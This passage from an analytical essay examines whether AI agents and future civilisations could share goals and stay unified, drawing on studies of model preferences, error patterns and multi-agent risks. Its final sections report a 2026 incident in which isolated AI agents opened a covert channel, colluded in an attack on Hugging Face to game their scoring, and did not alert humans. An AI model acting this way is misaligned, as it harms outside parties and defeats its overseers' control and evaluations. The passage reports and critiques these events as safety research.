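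Replacing agents at random doesn't require knowing which ones have changed. But it would favour any variant that could hide from replacement or corrupt the agents in charge of it. Better lie detection might expose such variants, though Bostrom noted that wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder.

Replacement returns an agent to its original state, so it also erases everything the agent has learned. The institution would have to restore that knowledge without the change in values. This is easy if the knowledge is a table of chemical reactions, but harder if the agent has spent 50 years with a new kind of mind and has come to think that hurting it is wrong, because it may be impossible to separate what the agent learned from how it came to feel.

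This is still the strongest argument that unity could last. It addresses death, bad copying and gradual corruption, which no human institution has been able to stop. It also doesn't require proof that every successor is trustworthy, as long as the institution can detect or replace enough of the bad ones.

### Questions the founders never considered

Exact storage preserves only the values the founders had. Suppose that 10,000 years from now people can merge two minds into one and later separate them, and the institution has to decide whether a merged mind gets one vote or two. The founders wrote nothing about this because it had never happened.

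If the institution has stored a founder's mind, it could consult the founder by starting a copy, explaining the question, recording the answer and switching the copy off. No copy would run long enough to change. A stored mind is a much better source of guidance than a written constitution, because it can respond to cases that no document mentions.

But somebody has to explain 10,000 years of history to the founder. A ten-minute briefing might leave out something important, while ten years of study might change the founder's values. Whoever wrote the briefing could also influence the answer. The institution could test for this by starting 1,000 copies of the founder and giving them different briefings. If 990 gave the same answer, it would probably come from the founder's values, but if they split 520 to 480, the answer would depend mostly on how the briefing presented the history.

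The institution could stay united after an even split by following the majority or tossing a coin, and everyone could accept the result as drivers accept a rule to keep left. Novelty therefore threatens the founders' values more than it threatens unity. It threatens unity when the parts care more about which answer is chosen than about having a common one. If millions of merged minds already existed, for instance, they might not accept a coin toss about their votes. Another danger is that parts of the civilisation may have to act before any answer can reach them.

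### Distance

No message can travel faster than light. The table gives the one-way delay for a message, and how long that delay would seem to a mind that thought a million times faster than a human.

| Distance | Delay | As the fast mind would experience it |
|---|---|---|
| Across the Earth's diameter | 0.04 seconds | About 12 hours |
| Between Earth and Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | About 6 to 42 years |
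| To the nearest star beyond the Sun | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |
| Across the galaxy | About 100,000 years | About 100 billion years |

Nobody knows whether minds will ever think that fast. If they did, two data centres on opposite sides of the Earth could each do half a day's thinking before either heard from the other, and a colony on Mars could have a new generation of leaders before it got a reply. A unified civilisation could partly deal with these delays by thinking slowly about its most important decisions and waiting for messages, but it couldn't do so in an emergency.

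Delay can make people on the same side act as if they disagreed. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814, but the news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. On 8 January the two armies fought the Battle of New Orleans. The British commander would presumably not have attacked if he had known that his own government had signed the treaty.

Still, distant parts can share a goal without sharing decisions. Suppose two colonies ten light years apart have the same objective and are considering a joint project. The project is worth 10 if both colonies build it and conditions are good at both, and nothing otherwise. Each colony that builds uses resources worth 4. Conditions at each colony are good half the time, independently of the other, and each colony can see only its own conditions.

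If they could talk, they would build only when conditions were good in both places. This happens a quarter of the time, so they would gain (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5 on average. If they can't talk in time and each builds whenever its own conditions are good, the project yields 2.5 on average but uses up 4, for a loss of 1.5. They do best never to build. Distance has reduced their average gain by 0.5, but it hasn't given either a reason to oppose the other. They also still pass the test for unity, since it wouldn't matter which of them decided for both.

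Copies of Critch and Russell's machine could look more divided than they are. A copy on a wet planet might serve farmer A while a copy on a dry planet serves farmer B, but they would agree again once they pooled their evidence.

A population can be unified even when its members cannot make decisions together. The expansion of the universe will eventually put most galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. If identical agents had settled several of them, each galaxy could have its own singleton by Bostrom's definition, but the agents would all still be pursuing the same goal.

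Distance is more dangerous if some part changes its goal, because the others would find out late and could do little about it. A colony on the far side of the galaxy could build up its forces for 100,000 years before news of its rebellion arrived, and help would take at least as long to get there. The civilisation would have to rely on each colony to check its own goal and restore it if it changed, and no outsider would notice if the checkers had gone wrong too.

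The other colonies might at least have time to defend themselves. If rebels set out at 99 per cent of the speed of light towards a colony 1,000 light years away, and news of their departure left at the same moment, the news would arrive about ten years before they did. Thinking faster makes it harder for distant minds to confer, but it would also give them longer to prepare. Minds that thought a million times faster than ours would experience those ten years as 10 million.

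A shared goal is also more likely to survive distance if it is complete. Colonies that know exactly what they want can work apart indefinitely, but those still working out what they value may reach different conclusions long before they can compare them. A civilisation could reduce this risk by deciding on its values before it spread, but it would then carry any mistake in them to every colony.

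## How far present AI agents share goals and act together

Companies already run thousands of copies of one AI model at once, so researchers can test some claims about unity on real agents. Most of these agents are language models, which usually choose each word partly at random. Two copies can therefore respond differently to the same request, which makes it harder to tell whether a model has one objective and whether its copies share it.

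### Preferences within one model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could represent a language model's preferences. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

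The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, less than 1 per cent of the time. Choosing at random between each pair would produce them in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as an expected utility maximiser would.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on stated preferences and forces a choice. A model with no view about two outcomes would still have to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is a high rate if there were many options, but an agent whose choices all served one ranking would name the top option almost every time.

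A model's answers about its values can also conflict with the ranking its choices imply. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

Libert and colleagues found larger inconsistencies when they gave nine models three dilemmas to act on. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene before its employer's legal review. The researchers worded each dilemma in five ways without changing the morally relevant facts. They also set the stakes at five levels and ran each combination 100 times. Including further trials in which one option was clearly better, each model made 10,500 decisions.

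For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model took a particular action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest change was 99 points. Two copies of that model could be given the same facts in different words and almost always make opposite decisions. They would then fail the test for unity, because it would matter which copy decided.

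The 99 points are the worst result from 15 combinations of dilemma and stakes, so rewording usually matters less. Three scripted dilemmas are also a small sample. But the result suggests that Mazeika and colleagues found so much order because they combined each model's answers to differently framed questions, which averages out some of the variation that Libert and colleagues set out to measure.

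### Errors on long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in a consistent way. They divided a model's error into bias, which comes from its average behaviour, and variance, which comes from differences between its attempts. The error is all bias if the model picks the same wrong answer 30 times, and mostly variance if it picks a different answer each time. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

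The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They normally ran each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

Longer tasks tend to be harder, which might explain the result, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts showed much more error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

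Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The measure supports this only partly, because variance's share can rise while variance itself falls. Suppose two models have these errors:

| | Bias (squared) | Variance | Total error | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
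| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The larger model's answers vary less between attempts, yet it scores as more incoherent because most of its bias is gone. The measure can also only be calculated against a right answer, so it detects mistakes more directly than conflicting aims. For example, a student who wants only to pass an exam will still give scattered answers when she has to guess.

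Models can have more consistent preferences as they grow and still make scattered errors on long tasks. Mazeika and colleagues measured which outcomes a model chooses when it only has to name one, while Hägele and colleagues measured how reliably it achieves one. Small differences also build up over a long task. If each copy of a model has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the usual course at each step and never returns, about 90 per cent of copies are still on course after 10 steps, but only 37 per cent after 100.

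Random errors of this kind threaten unity less than rival aims do. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced error-incoherence, because random errors partly cancel out. The conflicting goals of two factions would not cancel out this way, and neither would an irreversible random error.

### Similar answers from different models

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suspect this is because companies train their models on overlapping data.

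*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, the responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. It described this sameness as a long-term threat to human creativity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They labelled what each response compared time to and analysed the responses in several other ways, but did not find two clusters. They also objected that the original study had used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, since two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, whoever wrote them. Some extra similarity remained when they used a stricter baseline, but they could reliably increase the variety by changing the prompt. They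 leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Agents that behave alike can still be rivals, like copies of a program that each want to own the most paperclips, so even a real hivemind would not amount to a shared objective. Similar utilities are better evidence of a shared objective than similar metaphors, but agents with similar utilities can also be rivals. Some of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used are about "you", including one involving a parrot. Two models that both ranked it highly would look alike, though each might want the parrot for itself. GPT-4o's choices also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If every copy of a model did the same, the copies would have identical rankings but conflicting interests. These questions don't test whether each copy would value the other copies' wellbeing as much as its own.

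Models that are similar overall can also consistently make different choices in a particular situation. In another of Libert and colleagues' dilemmas, a customer asks a financial company's agent what the company does with personal data, and the company would prefer the agent to send only a link to its policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details nearly every time, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed the company's preference in 85 to 90 per cent of cases.

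### Cooperation without a shared goal

How well agents work together is also a poor guide to whether they share a goal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguish three ways in which a group of AI agents can go wrong:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two rescue teams search the same valley and nobody searches the next one.
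- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two countries fight over a river that they could have shared.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as when competing shops agree to keep prices high.

The rescue teams share one goal but work together badly, while the shops cooperate well even though each would still like to take the other's customers.

In many real cases, agents share some goals but not others. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine AI agents that deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All of them aim to get the aid delivered, but a government's agent prioritises its own citizens, while a charity's agent prioritises whoever needs help most. Someone watching them load the planes might think they had one objective until supplies ran short.

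Agents can avoid some miscoordination by adopting conventions, and they may not need a leader to do it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues describe language-model agents that interacted repeatedly, remembered earlier interactions, and came to agree on one of several labels. In some cases the group developed a bias towards a particular label even though the agents had shown no preference in their first interaction.

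A bias like this could arise from how agents react to failure. Suppose new agents choose labels P and Q equally often. When two agents fail to match, the one that chose P switches 40 per cent of the time and the one that chose Q switches 60 per cent. P will then get 60 per cent of the choices that follow a failure, on average, and will tend to take over. Testing the first choice of a single new agent would not reveal this bias, so tests of one copy may not predict what a population will do.

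The experiment tells us less about goals, because nothing important depended on which label the agents adopted. A test in which each available convention favoured some agents over others would reveal more. The debates that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues staged between models with different roles don't provide such a test, since no model could gain or lose anything from them.

### The July 2026 incident

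In a higher-stakes incident in July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, to test their computer security skills. The company meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model, and the rest were apparently copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

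In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was collusion, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI wanted them kept apart. Their motives were mostly similar but separate. Many had tasks that were impossible to do as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scoring and hoped the attack would reveal how it worked. METR had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By that classification, 97 joined to get information about the scoring or access to it, and 21 joined to help other agents or strengthen the group. (An agent could have several reasons.) The agents had little reason to compete, since one trick might have let them all pass and there is no sign that one agent's success would have hurt another.

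Some agents went further than self-interest required. They passed on discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. In several cases the sacrifice was small, because the agent thought it had already lost its chance of passing. But one agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others, and the first agent seems to have given in. An agent that cared about every copy's task as much as its own might have asked for evidence that the experiment was worthwhile, but would not have needed to weigh its own loss against the group's gain. The copies seem to have cared about one another to some extent, without sharing a single objective.

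This concern for others may also result from training. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

The agents also sometimes failed to coordinate. They developed rules for dividing up work and vetoing one another's plans, which often worked, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent, and some agents then began to sign their messages so that others could check who had sent them. Although the agents were copies of the same model, they could not tell from this what another copy had said or was about to do.

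### The agents that did not join

Many of the roughly 500 agents that exchanged messages but did not join the attack may never have faced the choice, because agents came and went over several days, so they cannot all be assumed to be dissenters. METR also looked at 533 agents that were already active when the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them joined, so at most about 53 did not. The tens of thousands of agents that never found the messages provide no evidence about who would have refused.

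METR describes one agent that refused outright because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another objected to a plan to email an outsider, and the agent that had suggested the plan dropped it. Agents this similar can therefore make opposite decisions about much the same question, so it made some difference which of them decided. They may still have had the same objectives, since the decisions could also differ because the agents had different tasks, had read different messages, and chose their words partly at random.

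It is more striking that so few agents refused. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but they usually carried on. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. If each of the 700 participants had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting somebody, the chance that none would is about 1 in 1,100. So either each agent's chance was much lower, or the agents influenced one another or shared blind spots. This supports the argument that copies of one model make poor critics of each other. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion, because OpenAI had not offered these agents a reward for informing, and some saw no easy way to report anything.

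A serious weakness of the investigation is that the records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making errors and sometimes adopting the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. Because this was an incident and not an experiment, there is no comparison group of agents whose tasks put them in competition.

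### Which premises the evidence reaches

The evidence is most relevant to Tivy's premise that the parts of a large agent become rivals. Hundreds of copies divided up their work for several days with only occasional disputes, so specialisation does not always produce rivalry quickly. But Tivy's argument is about parts that develop separate interests and compete for control. These agents had little time to develop such interests and little reason to compete.

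Mazeika and colleagues' results fit the idea that more capable agents come closer to having a utility function. They can't show that capability is the cause, because companies also train their models to give consistent answers. The similarity between models is weak evidence that intelligence leads to particular goals. The evidence would be stronger if equally capable models trained on very different data ended up with the same preferences.

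The case for merger depends on agents being able to verify one another's programs or build a successor they all trust. The agents in July relied on messages and promises instead. Their behaviour shows that copies with parallel aims can cooperate without proof, but not that agents with opposed aims would hand over everything they own. The incident also can't test Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligences with different goals would cooperate against humans, since nearly all these agents came from one model and were far from superintelligent.

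Experiments on present models can show whether real agents meet the conditions of Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems, but they cannot overturn the theorems. The studies provide no evidence about whether one agent could get far enough ahead to control the rest, because none involved an agent with that kind of lead. They also provide little evidence about whether unity would last. METR studied about four days of the group's activity, and a group with a 50 per cent chance of breaking up each month would still have about a 91 per cent chance of lasting that long.
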